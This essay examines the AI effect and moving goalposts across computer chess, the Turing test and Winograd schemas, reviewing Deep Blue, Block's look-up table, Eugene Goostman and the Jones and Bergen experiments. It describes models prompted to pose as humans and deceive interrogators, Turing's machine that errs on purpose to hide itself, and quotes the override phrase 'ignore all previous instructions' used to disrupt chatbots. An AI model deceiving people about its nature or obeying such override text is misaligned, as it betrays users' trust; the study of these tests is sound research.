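# Moving goalposts and the AI effect in criteria for machine belief, understanding and theory of mind

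## The AI effect and the terms of the dispute

The AI effect is the tendency to stop counting an ability as a sign of intelligence or mind once a machine has it. People who complain of it usually accuse someone of moving the goalposts, which means changing the criteria for success after a machine has met them, without independent reason. The complaint is about as old as programs that play checkers, and it now comes up mostly in disputes about language models. These are neural networks trained on large amounts of text to predict how text continues, and usually trained further to follow instructions.

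The accusation of moving the goalposts is not always fair. Sometimes people discover that a test is bad only when something that plainly lacks the ability in question passes it. Critics who revise a test may therefore be repairing it, or they may be setting an unreachable bar, meaning a criterion that no performance or internal evidence from a machine could satisfy. Much of the argument over whether machines think, understand or believe is about which of these the critics are doing.

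### Two claims under one name

The best-known statement of the effect comes from Pamela McCorduck's history of the field, *Machines Who Think* (1979). McCorduck wrote that every time somebody got a computer to do something, such as play good checkers, "there was a chorus of critics to say, but that's not thinking". The 2004 edition also describes an "odd paradox" in which other fields absorb the AI programs that succeed, leaving AI researchers with the problems nobody has solved. People tend to quote the two remarks interchangeably, although the first is about what counts as evidence of a mind and the second is about working technology losing the name "AI".

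The claim about the label has plenty of historical support. O'Toole (2024), in *As soon as it works, no one calls it AI anymore*, gives the example of symbolic mathematics. Early AI researchers wrote programs to factor polynomials and do calculus, and made such progress that the work became a branch of algorithm design. O'Toole, who traces the origins of quotations, also lists similar sayings, from a 1971 description of AI as problems "we do not yet know how to solve properly by computer" to anonymous quips of the 1980s that anything useful isn't AI. Accepting this history doesn't commit anyone to a conclusion about minds. Bender (2026) argues that "artificial intelligence" was a marketing term from the start, which John McCarthy and three colleagues needed to group a mixed set of problems in a funding proposal. If that is right, a change in what the term covers is even weaker evidence about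 minds. In any case, companies now readily use "AI" to describe products that work.

*Intelligence is whatever machines cannot (yet) do* (2024), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, recounts a dinner at which an entrepreneur said that the new language models impressed him but were clearly not intelligent. The post holds that ordinary usage determines what "intelligent" means, much as it does for "water". On this view, a change in usage is not itself an error, but it is an error to present the new usage as a discovery about the machine.

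Larry Tesler's much-repeated remark has two versions, one for each claim. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter quoted it in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) as "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet", which is about the label. Tesler says in *CV* that his actual words, from around 1970, were "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet". He explains that many people define humanity partly by its supposedly unique intelligence, so they think whatever a machine or an animal can do must be something else. This correction seems to rest on Tesler's own memory, since the earliest use of the "intelligence" wording on O'Toole's list is from 2017.

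In 2002, the roboticist Rodney Brooks described a slightly different trigger, observing that people regard a system as "just computation" once they understand how it works. Success and explanation can come at different times, and in chess the explanation came almost half a century before the success.

### What people expected chess to show

Shannon (1950) anticipated the AI effect in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*. He argued that because people generally believed skilful chess required thinking, a machine that played well would force us either to admit that mechanized thinking was possible or "to further restrict our concept of 'thinking'". Others expected only the first response. Allen Newell, Clifford Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote in 1958 that anyone who built a successful chess machine would apparently have reached "the core of human intellectual endeavor". Ensmenger (2011)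 recounts in *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?* that Simon repeated the line in 1973 to defend chess as the field's fruit fly, a simple case for studying something general.

Skill at chess was thus a marker, an observable performance or internal feature that people take as evidence of a mental state or capacity. A criterion is a stated condition for attributing that state or capacity, usually that certain markers are present. An example is "it thinks if it can beat the world champion." How good a criterion is depends on what psychologists call construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the capacity it is named after. A chess match measures skill at chess. People assumed that it also tested thought, and for a long time they couldn't check this because the only good players were human.

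Hofstadter made the assumption explicit in 1979, when he predicted that no program built only for chess would ever beat everyone. He thought one that could would be generally intelligent and as temperamental as a person, and might answer an invitation to play with "No, I'm bored with chess. Let's talk about poetry."

In February 1996 IBM's Deep Blue won the first game of a match against the world champion, Garry Kasparov, who recovered and won the match. The Spokesman-Review's *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*, a New York Times story from that month, collected reactions. "My God, I used to think chess required thought," Hofstadter said. "Now, I realize it doesn't." Computers' gains over the previous decade had persuaded him that chess was lesser than music and writing, which he believed needed a soul. He said it would be "a terrible thing" if a computer produced music or literature of real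 artistic quality. Paul Saffo, a technology forecaster, asked what the "new arbitrary measure" would be, and suggested Go or a tax return that escapes an audit. Simon, who had predicted in 1957 that a computer would be champion within ten years, conceded that the date was wrong and that he had not foreseen how much brute calculation would contribute, but he still called what Deep Blue did thinking. The philosopher John Searle also kept his position, that human intelligence required consciousness, and called Deep Blue "a hunk of junk".

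Kasparov lost the rematch in May 1997 by 3.5 games to 2.5, the first match defeat of his career, according to Chabris in *Brave New Chess World*. By then a narrow program had refuted Hofstadter's forecast, and one could conclude either that Deep Blue was generally intelligent or that world-class chess does not require general intelligence. Davis, in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, had already given good grounds for the second conclusion after the 1996 match. Deep Blue could not answer whether a bishop on a black square would ever stand on a white one, or what checkmate is. It could only generate the next move. Those failures are evidence against its general intelligence whoever wins the match, so they are an independent reason to drop chess as a marker of general intelligence.

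The rest of the revision looks weaker. Hofstadter replaced chess with music and literature because they deal with things like mortality and joy, but this again assumed something about what it takes to produce them. Davis credited Kasparov's 1996 victory to a human power of abstraction, the ability to step outside the game and find the machine's weak spots. Davis then said that the essential point would stand even if a later program overcame this advantage. If so, the 1996 result cannot have been much evidence for that point.

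Hofstadter's view kept changing. In a 2007 interview he said he would not have predicted that a "rather boring" program design would beat the champion, and that such a program had nothing like human thought. In Longreads' *The Man Who Would Teach Machines to Think*, he asks "so what?" about Deep Blue, since its play revealed nothing about how Kasparov sees a chessboard. By 2023, with language models in wide use, he told an interviewer he was terrified of systems that might become as incomprehensible to us as we are to cockroaches. His earlier revisions therefore did not come from a fixed refusal to give machines credit.

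### How far "brute force" was a fair objection

The commonest complaint about Deep Blue was that it won by brute force. Shannon had described the basic method in 1950. The program needs a rough score for any position, and one of Shannon's examples was

f(P) = Σ wᵢ(nᵢ − nᵢ′) + smaller terms,

where nᵢ is the number of White's pieces of one kind, nᵢ′ is the number of Black's, and the weight wᵢ is 1 for pawns, 3 for knights and for bishops, 5 for rooks, 9 for queens and 200 for the king. The smaller terms reward mobility and penalize badly placed pawns. Then the program looks ahead. Suppose White has three possible moves, and Black's best replies to them lead to scores of +1, −7 and −6. White should choose the move that leads to +1. A deeper search repeats the step, taking the maximum wherever White is to move and the minimum wherever Black is, which is why programmers call the method minimax.

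No machine can examine every variation to the end of a chess game. Shannon put the number of variations at about 10<sup>120</sup>, and at one variation per microsecond, a machine would need more than 10<sup>90</sup> years to calculate its first move. A program can examine all variations to a fixed depth (Shannon's type A) or search only the promising ones more deeply (type B). Shannon preferred type B as closer to human play, but Ensmenger shows that every improvement in hardware made type A programs stronger, and that by the 1970s programmers had almost completely abandoned type B. Deep Blue's 512 processors examined 200 million positions a second to, as Time magazine put it, "create the illusion that Deep Blue is thinking".

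When an earlier machine, Deep Thought, beat a grandmaster, McCarthy (1989) was already objecting that it had used millions of times as much computation as its opponent. So Krašovec (2025), in *The AI effect today*, goes too far in writing that the denial of AI's intelligence "always comes ex post". Some of the chess critics had formed their objection years in advance, although McCarthy was criticizing the state of the science more than the standing of the machine.

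After Kasparov's defeat, McCarthy (1997) objected in *AI as Sport* that computer chess had developed as genetics might have if geneticists had spent their time since 1910 breeding fruit flies for racing. Human players discard most moves without examining them, and they divide a position into parts, such as the king's side and the queen's side, which they analyse somewhat separately. An early Soviet program could reject a move by analogy with one that had failed in a parallel position, whereas the programs of 1997 spent most of their time rejecting the same moves millions of times. They used computing power in place of all three techniques. McCarthy suggested that on a board 8 squares by 32, people would play almost as well as before, but programs built on the existing principles could not search deeply enough to play well.

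The brute-force objection is fair insofar as it identifies what Deep Blue's victory left unexplained and where the same methods should fail. McCarthy pointed to Go, in which a position can have up to 361 moves and programs were then weak. Go programs stayed behind the best professionals until 2016, when DeepMind's AlphaGo won by adding neural networks to search. It had no explicit step for dividing up the board, which McCarthy had thought indispensable. As a remedy, McCarthy also proposed tournaments with severe limits on computation, and he claimed that champion-level play needed enormously less computation than Deep Blue used. Kasparov has since observed that a smartphone app can be stronger than Deep Blue.

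Much of the commentary in 1997 went further and held that a program that searches "blindly" has no intelligence at all. McDermott (1997), in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, thought this was a fallacy. He argued that any real explanation of intelligence will break it down into smaller steps that are not themselves intelligent, and that a single neuron operates as blindly as anything in Deep Blue. Grandmasters cannot report how they play either, since they are unaware of nearly everything their brains do. If much of their skill consists of comparing the board with 10,000 positions they have studied, we still call the result insight, but we would call the same process a trick in a program because we could see the laborious checking. McDermott's own objection was that Deep Blue was narrow. It could not recognize a chess piece or talk about the game it had just won, so he considered it at most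 "a little bit" intelligent.

McDermott and Hofstadter drew opposite conclusions from the same comparison. Hofstadter said that one can bypass deep thinking in chess "the way you can fly without flapping your wings". McDermott said that denying Deep Blue really thinks about chess is like denying that an airplane really flies because it doesn't flap. Hofstadter treats thinking as one way to get the result, while McDermott treats it as the result itself, so no number of games against Kasparov could settle their disagreement.

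### The opposite error, and the words in dispute

People also attribute more of a mind to machines than they have. This error is called the ELIZA effect, after a program that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at MIT in the 1960s. ELIZA imitated a psychotherapist, largely by rephrasing the user's statements as questions, and Weizenbaum was dismayed by how quickly ordinary people came to feel that it understood them. Hofstadter, who also wrote about the effect, gave the example of someone who takes the "THANK YOU" on a cash machine's screen for gratitude.

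Krašovec places the AI effect and the ELIZA effect at two ends of one scale, because in both, people measure any intelligence against the human kind. The same change of mind can look like an AI effect or like the correction of an ELIZA effect. A user who reads ELIZA's script and stops believing in its sympathy has corrected an ELIZA effect, but an onlooker sees what Brooks described, a person withdrawing credit from a machine after learning how it works. Psychologists have run experiments on when and why people withdraw credit, but whether they are right to do so depends on what the machine can do and how it does it.

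It also depends on which capacity is at issue. To believe something is to take it to be true, and a belief normally shows in what its holder says and does. Someone who believes that a shop closes at six will hurry at half past five. Understanding is a grasp of what something means or how it works that carries over to new questions. Someone who understands how a bishop moves in chess can work out that it always stays on squares of the same colour. Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, knowledge and intentions to oneself and others and to reason from them. It allows a person who knows that the shop is open until eight to predict that someone who believes it closes at six will hurry. Philosophers contest these simplified definitions, and some, like Searle, hold that nothing without consciousness really has these capacities.

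For any of these capacities, five questions can help to sort out a case in which critics revised or dismissed a test after a machine had passed it:

1. Did anyone state the objection before a system passed?
2. Does the revised test say what would pass it?
3. Do the critics hold humans to it, and has anyone measured humans on it?
4. Did the revision predict failures that researchers then found?
5. Did critics accept the result when later systems passed the revised test?

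## The Turing test

The Turing test asks whether a machine can converse in writing so well that people cannot tell it from a human being. *The Essential Turing* (Copeland, 2004) notes that Alan Turing had sketched a restricted form of the test at the end of an earlier paper, with a chess player guessing whether the opponent was a person or a machine. Conversation is a much wider test than chess because the interrogator can bring up almost any subject, so a program as narrow as Deep Blue would fail at once. No program passed under controlled conditions for more than seventy years, and critics spent much of that time arguing that a pass would prove little. Many of their objections were old by the time language models passed.

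### What Turing proposed

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, began with the question "Can machines think?" He thought it absurd to answer this with an opinion poll on how people use the words, so he replaced it with a question about a game. In the "imitation game", a man and a woman exchange typed messages with an interrogator in another room, who tries to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, while the woman tries to help. A machine then takes the man's part, and Turing asks whether the interrogator will be wrong as often as before. Later in the paper a man takes the woman's part, and most experimenters have since dropped gender and set a machine against a person.

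Taken literally, this makes the pass mark the man's own rate of success. Many people have instead taken a pass mark from a forecast later in Turing's paper. Turing believed that in about fifty years computers would play so well that an average interrogator would have at most a 70 percent chance of making the right identification after five minutes. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that this is a prediction about machines around the year 2000, not part of the criterion. Turing also predicted that by the end of the century one could speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted". He would not let usage settle the question, but he expected usage to change. In 1997, many people still disagreed with those who said Deep Blue was thinking.

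Turing accepted that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking and still lose the game because it is so unlike human thought. His argument concerned only machines that did well. He also expected the machine to deceive. In one of his sample exchanges, the witness takes about thirty seconds to add 34957 and 70764 and answers 105621, which is 100 too low. Turing later says that a machine built for the game would make arithmetical mistakes on purpose, because perfect accuracy would give it away.

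The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson argued in a 1949 lecture that no machine could equal a brain until it wrote a sonnet "because of thoughts and emotions felt" and knew that it had written it. Turing replied that, on the most extreme version of this view, one could be sure that a machine thinks only by being the machine. The same would hold for other people, but instead of arguing about it continually, we usually adopt "the polite convention that everyone thinks". He imagined giving the sonnet-writing machine an oral examination, like those used to test whether a student understands something or has learnt it "parrot fashion". The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day", and the machine answers that it wouldn't scan. The examiner then suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, and the machine objects that nobody wants to be compared to one. Turing doubted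 that Jefferson would still call the machine "an easy contrivance" if it kept up answers like these.

This is a good reply to anyone who demands certainty about machines but not about people. It works less well against someone who extends the convention to other people because they have similar brains and bodies, and who thinks this reason doesn't apply to a computer.

Turing noted that describing how a machine could do something supposedly beyond it does not make much of an impression, because people think the method "is really rather base". Half a century later, Rodney Brooks made nearly the same observation about people dismissing such methods as "just computation".

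### Block's look-up table

The philosopher Ned Block thought that even flawless conversation would not be enough. Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, first repaired the test. Human judges may be gullible, as ELIZA's users were, or may turn down an intelligent machine because its style is machine-like. Block therefore removed the judge and considered the view that intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone might say. He wrote "capacity" because an intelligent person may be paralysed or may choose to act stupid. Then he described a machine with this capacity and no intelligence:

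1. Fix the length of the conversation at, say, an hour. A person can type only a finite number of different strings of sentences in that time.
2. Some of these strings read as conversations in which one party's contributions are all sensible. Suppose that a very large team of programmers lists every such string, perhaps by imagining what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.
3. The interrogator types a sentence, A. The machine finds the listed strings that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B.
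4. The interrogator types C. The machine finds the strings that begin with A, B and C, picks one and types its fourth sentence. It continues in this way until the hour is up.
5. The machine can now reply sensibly to anything, but a programmer thought of every reply in advance. Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster".
6. The capacity to reply sensibly is therefore not sufficient for intelligence. Whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it, a doctrine Block calls psychologism.

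John McCarthy mentioned a machine of this kind in passing in 1956, but Block worked out the argument and answered a long list of objections. One objection is that nobody could build the table. Block uses an estimate of 10<sup>30</sup> grammatical twenty-word sentences and supposes that 10<sup>15</sup> of them make sense. If an hour's test needs about a hundred sentences, there are (10<sup>15</sup>)<sup>100</sup> = 10<sup>1500</sup> possible strings, more than there are particles in the universe. He replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is disputing a claim about what intelligence is.

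That reply seems right, but it makes the argument less useful for judging an actual machine. If no one can build the table, then a system that talks sensibly for an hour is working some other way. Block shows that good conversation does not guarantee intelligence, but it could still be strong evidence of it. He tried to apply the argument to real machines by suggesting that a modest store of prepared conversations plus ELIZA's tricks might do as well as most people, who get bored and misread things. This is a guess about engineering, and programs built along those lines never reached the human level in controlled tests.

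One objection is that the programmers could not prepare for a test of random length. Block answers that no human could pass a test lasting five hundred years either. He also denies being a chauvinist about human brains, since he would call Martians intelligent if they behaved like us but processed information quite differently. He excludes one kind of processing because he says it lacks the necessary "richness", though he admits he cannot say much about what this richness is. In *Behaviorism and psychologism*, Hanoch Ben-Yami accepts that the machine is unintelligent but argues that this is because of its linguistic behaviour rather than its inner workings.

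### Eugene Goostman

The first widely reported pass came in June 2014, at an event held at the Royal Society in London. According to the University of Reading's *Turing Test success marks milestone in computing history* (2014), a program called Eugene Goostman convinced 33% of 30 judges that it was human. The organisers had set the pass mark at 30%, the figure implied by Turing's forecast. Each judge talked for five minutes with a machine and a person at once. Goostman posed as a 13-year-old boy, and its creator, Vladimir Veselov, said that this age made it reasonable for the character not to know everything.

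The computer scientist Stuart Shieber rejected the claim within days, in *No, the Turing Test has not been passed* (2014). On his reading of Turing, a machine passes only if judges do no better than chance at identifying it in an open-ended conversation, whereas Goostman's judges identified it correctly almost 70% of the time. One of them estimated that a judge got only four or five rounds of chat with each partner, and Shieber had previously argued that a severe time limit spoils the test. He had also explained in an earlier book that Turing's 70% forecast describes a much easier test, which ELIZA had arguably already passed.

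Goostman's conversation was poor. In *My Conversation with "Eugene Goostman"*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson records asking the program how many legs a camel has. It answered "Something between 2 and 4. Maybe, three?" and gave the same answer about an ant. Slate (2014) explained that such a program gets through a five-minute test by talking so much that the judge says little, and by lowering the judge's expectations with a claim to be young and foreign.

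Shieber's conditions were stricter than the organisers', but this was arguably not moving the goalposts, because he had published the grounds for them earlier and the results of a few simple questions supported him. Later data also suggest that 30% is a poor pass mark. In an experiment described below, paid online participants picked ELIZA, a program from the 1960s, over a real person 27% of the time, only three percentage points below that mark.

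### The Jones and Bergen experiments

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California San Diego, used a two-party version of the Turing test in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024). In this version, an interrogator talks to one witness for five minutes and then says whether it was a human or an AI. Jones and Bergen preregistered their hypotheses and recruited 500 people through Prolific, a platform that pays research participants. Interrogators judged OpenAI's GPT-4 to be human in 54% of games, the older GPT-3.5 in 50% and ELIZA in 22%. They judged real humans to be human in only 67%.

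Whether GPT-4 passed depends on the pass mark. Jones and Bergen set it at 50%, because interrogators who score 50% are doing no better than chance. Interrogators who weren't trying would also score about 50%, so the study included ELIZA as a check, and its low score showed that people could spot a weak program. But humans did significantly better than GPT-4. If passing requires a machine to be taken for human as often as people are, GPT-4 failed.

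The three-party version, which is closer to Turing's, removes this ambiguity. The interrogator talks to a human and a machine side by side and has to decide which is human, so a machine that does as well as the humans wins half the time. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) is the final version of results that appeared in 2025. Jones and Bergen recruited 126 undergraduates and 158 Prolific participants, who each played four rounds as interrogator and four as the human witness. The five-minute studies yielded 1,023 games.

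Jones and Bergen tested GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B with two prompts each. The minimal prompt told the model that it was in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator it was human, and gave it some facts about the game and recent news. The persona prompt also told it to act as a young, introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Jones and Bergen had chosen this persona after trying five prompts on seven models. To answer the complaint that five minutes is too short, they later ran 396 fifteen-minute games with 205 new Prolific participants. They used GPT-5 for these games because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then.

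The table gives the percentage of games in which interrogators picked the machine as the human.

| Machine witness | Undergraduates, 5 min | Prolific, 5 min | Both 5-min groups | Prolific, 15 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 69 | 76 | 73 | – |
| GPT-5, persona | – | – | – | 59 |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, persona | 45 | 65 | 56 | 56 |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, minimal prompt | 26 | 47 | 38 | – |
| GPT-4.5, minimal prompt | 28 | 42 | 36 | – |
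| ELIZA | 18 | 27 | 23 | 17 |
| GPT-4o, minimal prompt | 17 | 25 | 21 | – |

In both groups, interrogators judged GPT-4.5 with the persona to be the human more often than they judged the real person to be, by a margin larger than chance would explain. The undergraduates were somewhat better interrogators, perhaps because they could ask each other about campus life, but they still mistook GPT-4.5 for the human most of the time. The fifteen-minute games contained nearly three times as many messages, yet interrogators still could not tell the human from either language model. LLaMa's score among Prolific participants fell from 65% to 56%, however, so the extra time may have helped a little.

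GPT-4.5's score of 73% is odd in a test of indistinguishability, because an interrogator who reversed every verdict would identify it correctly 73% of the time. Jones and Bergen answer that people also differ in how human they seem, so if two real people competed, one of them might win most games too. They suggest that the human witnesses might have matched GPT-4.5 if they had also adopted the persona of an introverted 19-year-old.

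### What the judges relied on

Interrogators rarely used the kind of question Turing had in mind. In the three-party games, 61% made small talk and 50% probed opinions, feelings or humour. Only 12% tested knowledge or reasoning. When they explained their verdicts, they mostly mentioned style and the flow of the conversation, and some said they could "just tell". The interrogators who did best typed something bizarre or tried a standard trick for disrupting a language model, such as telling it to ignore all previous instructions. Ignorance was also a good sign that a witness was human, since a language model has to imitate it.

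ELIZA won occasionally, and some interrogators chose it because it didn't behave as they expected an AI to, rather than out of gullibility. One wrote that an AI would not be so rude. The interrogators were comparing each witness with their own ideas of a person and a machine, and both ideas change as people get used to chatbots.

The persona prompt roughly doubled GPT-4.5's score. Without it, GPT-4.5 did not do significantly better than ELIZA in either group. GPT-4o's 21% also reflects its instructions more than the model itself, because it had reached 77% with a persona in a two-party test. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen explains that the models can appear humanlike but are worse at working out how to do so. This is a real limitation, and perhaps a surprising one in systems that have so much information about people, but it does not invalidate the pass.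 Jones and Bergen point out that some instruction is unavoidable, since a language model with no prompt would say it was an AI.

Goostman's persona excused answers that made no sense, whereas GPT-4.5 had to hold a conversation that people preferred to one with a human.

Software has since done better than people on the same conversations. *Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether programs could pick out the human witness in 557 pairs of transcripts from the three-party games. GPTZero, a commercial detector that looks for the statistical patterns of machine-written text, was right 89% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 55% for the original human judges. The persona made the task harder for both people and language models: human accuracy fell from 69% to 40%, and Claude's from 96% to 59%. GPTZero's accuracy held up, but on pairs that included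 ELIZA it was right only 59% of the time, while Claude was right every time.

So the language models leave traces that people miss. These traces may have nothing to do with thought, since GPTZero can detect them without information about what a speaker believes or wants, much as handwriting can identify a person. A new requirement that machines fool GPTZero would therefore test for something other than thought. Hager and colleagues also caution that the best judges were released after the models they judged and may have seen such text in training.

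They found no simple tendency for longer dialogues to be easier. *The Collective Turing Test* (2025) also found no significant effect of length when people tried to tell real group discussions from generated ones, which they managed 61% of the time.

### Reactions to the pass

Some critics responded that the experiments had measured deception. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) argues that persona prompts biased the test towards deceptive strategies and away from a model's raw ability to converse. It adds that a pass shows only that AI can be optimised for a very simple version of the test, at which humans also do badly. Jones agrees about the deception, and has called the test "a game about lying for the models". If this is a fault, however, it has been in the test since 1950, when Turing described a male player who lies about his hair and a machine that makes deliberate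 arithmetic mistakes.

Another response, which has some support, is that Turing never meant the game as a criterion. He called the original question "too meaningless to deserve discussion", and in a 1952 radio discussion he said that his question was not the same as asking whether machines think, though near enough for the purpose. His friend Robin Gandy remembered him reading parts of the paper aloud with a smile and sometimes a giggle. Yet the paper refers to "our criterion for 'thinking'", and Turing expected most people who raised the objection from consciousness to end up accepting the test. Although he did not offer a definition, it is harder to maintain that he offered no standard.

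Others want a harder test before they call the result a pass. In a discussion of the 2025 results on the Effective Altruism Forum, under the heading *Large language models pass the Turing test*, one reader asked for further conditions. Jones and Bergen themselves propose tests lasting an hour or more, expert interrogators, rewards for correct answers, and practice with feedback. These changes would be informative, particularly since no interrogator trait they measured, including familiarity with chatbots, consistently predicted success.

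*In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (Gonçalves, 2025) accepts that language models now enable machines to pass the test, and defends it against six common criticisms, including that it encourages fooling people. Gonçalves traces most of these criticisms to Joseph Weizenbaum's influential reinterpretation of the test, and thinks a close reading of Turing's paper refutes four of the six. Chen and colleagues also accept that machines pass the test in a February 2026 comment in Nature.

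Many of those who deny that passing the test shows thought have not changed their minds. Jefferson's lecture is older than the test. Searle argued in 1980 that the right behaviour is not enough, Block followed in 1981, and the philosopher Donald Davidson later objected that typed words alone cannot show what they are about. These arguments may be bad, but nobody invented them to exclude GPT-4.5.

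Bergen's position is more mixed. In 2024 he and Jones already held that the test gives at best "probabilistic support" for intelligence. In 2026 he said that seeing machines pass "forces us to rethink what it measures", and that it increasingly measures humanlikeness. He revised his view after the event, but the records of what interrogators asked and why they decided as they did gave him an independent reason. *Assessing LLMs in Art Contexts* (2025) looks more like the AI effect. It cites the three-party result, says that the test's historical role seems to be ending, and turns to understanding, interpretation and the evaluation of creativity as what sets human intelligence apart. Hofstadter had turned from chess to music in much the same way. The pass may well be a reason to look for a new test, but it isn't evidence that creativity is the right thing to test.

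A field can seem to move the goalposts even if few of its members do. People who trusted the test may stop mentioning it once a machine has passed, so that most of those still discussing it are people who never trusted it.

### The five questions

Critics had stated most of the objections before any language model passed the test, including the complaint about personas, which Goostman's critics made in 2014. The demands for expert interrogators and for tests of several hours are harder to date. They matter more as proposals that someone can try than as evidence of bad faith.

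The critics differ widely in how clearly they say what would satisfy them. Shieber asked for an open-ended conversation, without a tight time limit, in which judges could tell the machine from a person only at chance level. That is clear enough to test, although he did not specify a length. Block rules out one design but does not say which designs would be acceptable, so an engineer could not use his paper to determine when a machine had met his standard. Jefferson's demand is impossible to satisfy in practice if the only way to confirm that a machine meets it is to be that machine.

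In every game of the three-party test, the judge compares a human with the machine, and the humans lost nearly three-quarters of their games against GPT-4.5 with its persona. People do not have to meet Jefferson's standard, because the polite convention is to assume that everyone thinks.

The predictions have a mixed record. Goostman's critics expected simple questions to expose it, and those questions did. Fifteen-minute tests gave little support to the worry that five minutes was too short to reveal the language models' weaknesses, though a test of several hours might still support it. Suspicion of personas was justified, at least in the sense that GPT-4.5's score fell by half without one.

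Jones, Bergen and Gonçalves all say that machines have passed the Turing test, while others won't say so until someone runs a harder version. Block's argument gives no reason to wait, because he assumed that the machine performed perfectly and denied that this showed anything about its intelligence.

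## Winograd schemas as a test of understanding

The Winograd Schema Challenge is a reading test designed to replace the Turing test. Hector Levesque, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, proposed it in 2010 and developed it with Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern. It involves no conversation, judges or deception, and its designers said in advance what kind of question would let a machine succeed without understanding. Machines reached about 90% within a decade. Davis and Morgenstern then concluded that the test had not measured what they wanted it to.

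### How a schema works

A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences containing an ambiguous pronoun. The sentences differ in one or two words, and that difference changes what the pronoun refers to. Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern give this example in *The Winograd Schema Challenge*: "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big." Here "it" refers to the trophy. If "small" replaces "big", "it" refers to the suitcase. The grammar is the same in both sentences, so a reader seems to need some knowledge of how objects fit into containers. The schemas are named after Terry Winograd, a language researcher who published such a pair in 1972.

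The machine gets one sentence from each pair, chosen at random, and picks one of two answers. Guessing scores 50% on average, and so does any method that ignores the changed word, such as always choosing the noun nearest the pronoun, because it gives the same answer to both sentences in a pair and is wrong about one.

Levesque and colleagues objected mainly that Turing's test requires a machine to pretend to be a person and lets it evade questions by joking or changing the subject, as programs did in the Loebner competition, a restricted version of the test. Judges may also disagree about the same transcript. A Winograd schema has one correct answer, and a person can complete fifty in about 25 minutes.

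"The Winograd Schema Challenge" makes a strong and a weak claim about what success would show. The strong claim is that anything that answers a series of schemas correctly is very probably "thinking in the full-bodied sense we usually reserve for people". The weak claim is that it is very probably behaving in a way that we would say shows thinking in people. The paper favours the weak claim because it avoids the philosophical question that Turing had also tried to avoid. Block's look-up table is an objection only to the strong claim.

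### The condition on word statistics

The designers required schemas to be "Google-proof", meaning that no obvious statistical test over a large body of text should reliably give the answer. They rejected a sentence in which a racecar zooms by a school bus because "it" was going so fast. People often mention racecars and speed together, so a program could answer without working out what happened. Replacing the racecar with a delivery truck solves the problem. They also noted that schemas are Google-proof only if nobody has posted the answers on the Web.

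They were less clear about what to conclude if a statistical system passed anyway. In one passage they call the challenge "agnostic" about methods and say that if statistics over large collections of text work better, "so be it". In another they say that a system using only statistics, without world knowledge or anything that simulates reasoning, would violate the spirit of the test. Language models learn from the statistics of text, but it is disputed whether they acquire world knowledge by doing so.

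### From chance to 90 percent

The only contest took place in 2016. According to the challenge's official NYU page, *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, the top score was 58%, no prize was awarded and there was no second round. In Quanta Magazine's *What Does It Mean for AI to Understand?* (2021), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell recalls a colleague's joke that a machine unable to tell what "it" refers to was unlikely to take over the world.

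*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) traces later progress on the challenge. In 2018 a rule-based program that searched the web became the first to beat chance on the whole published set of 273 questions, scoring 57.1%. In November 2019 RoBERTa, a language model with extra training on similar questions, reached 90.1%. OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 88.3% in 2020 without such training. By late 2021, according to Mitchell, models trained on the task had reached about 97% on a related set. People usually score between 92% and 97%.

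### What was wrong with the questions

Critics first pointed to the size of the test. Trichelair, Emami and colleagues (2018) warned in *How Reasonable are Common-Sense Reasoning Tasks* that a score above chance might be luck. They calculated that if ten programs guessed at random, the best would have more than a one-in-three chance of exceeding 55%. That is a good reason to distrust a score of 57%, but luck cannot explain a score of 90%. Kocijan and colleagues reply that even 100 questions are more than enough to distinguish guessing from human-level performance.

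Trichelair and colleagues also found that 37 of the 273 questions broke the designers' condition that word associations shouldn't give away the answer. In one, a tree crashes through the roof of a house, and "it" has to be repaired (the roof) or, in the other version, removed (the tree). People write about repairing roofs far more often than about repairing trees. The largest version they tested of GPT-2, an earlier OpenAI model, got 92% of these 37 questions right but only 66% of the others.

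They then edited the test items slightly so that the right answer changed or a memorised pattern no longer helped. Where a sentence allowed it, they swapped the two candidates, so that Janie failed to pass the ball to Emma instead of the other way round. GPT-2's accuracy fell from 68% to 62%, and the accuracy of a group of 14 smaller language models fell from 63% to 53%, close to guessing.

Word association therefore explains a good part of the early scores but much less of the later ones. In *Back to Square One*, Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2021) tested a version of RoBERTa that scored 89.7% on the full set and 89.5% without the questions that Trichelair and colleagues had identified.

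Elazar and colleagues did find subtler cues. They deleted both candidates from each sentence, leaving fragments like "doesn't fit into because it is too large", or kept only the part with the pronoun. RoBERTa was still given the two possible answers. Nobody should be able to do better than guess on such questions, but RoBERTa got 61% and 65% right. The researchers suspect that it had memorised the trophy sentence, a standard example that articles have cited hundreds of times.

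They also proposed giving credit only when a model answers both questions in a twin pair correctly. This lowered RoBERTa's score to 79%, compared with 25% for guessing. People who answer 92% of single questions correctly must get at least 84% of the pairs right, since each mistake can affect only one pair. RoBERTa was therefore still behind people, but much closer to them than to chance.

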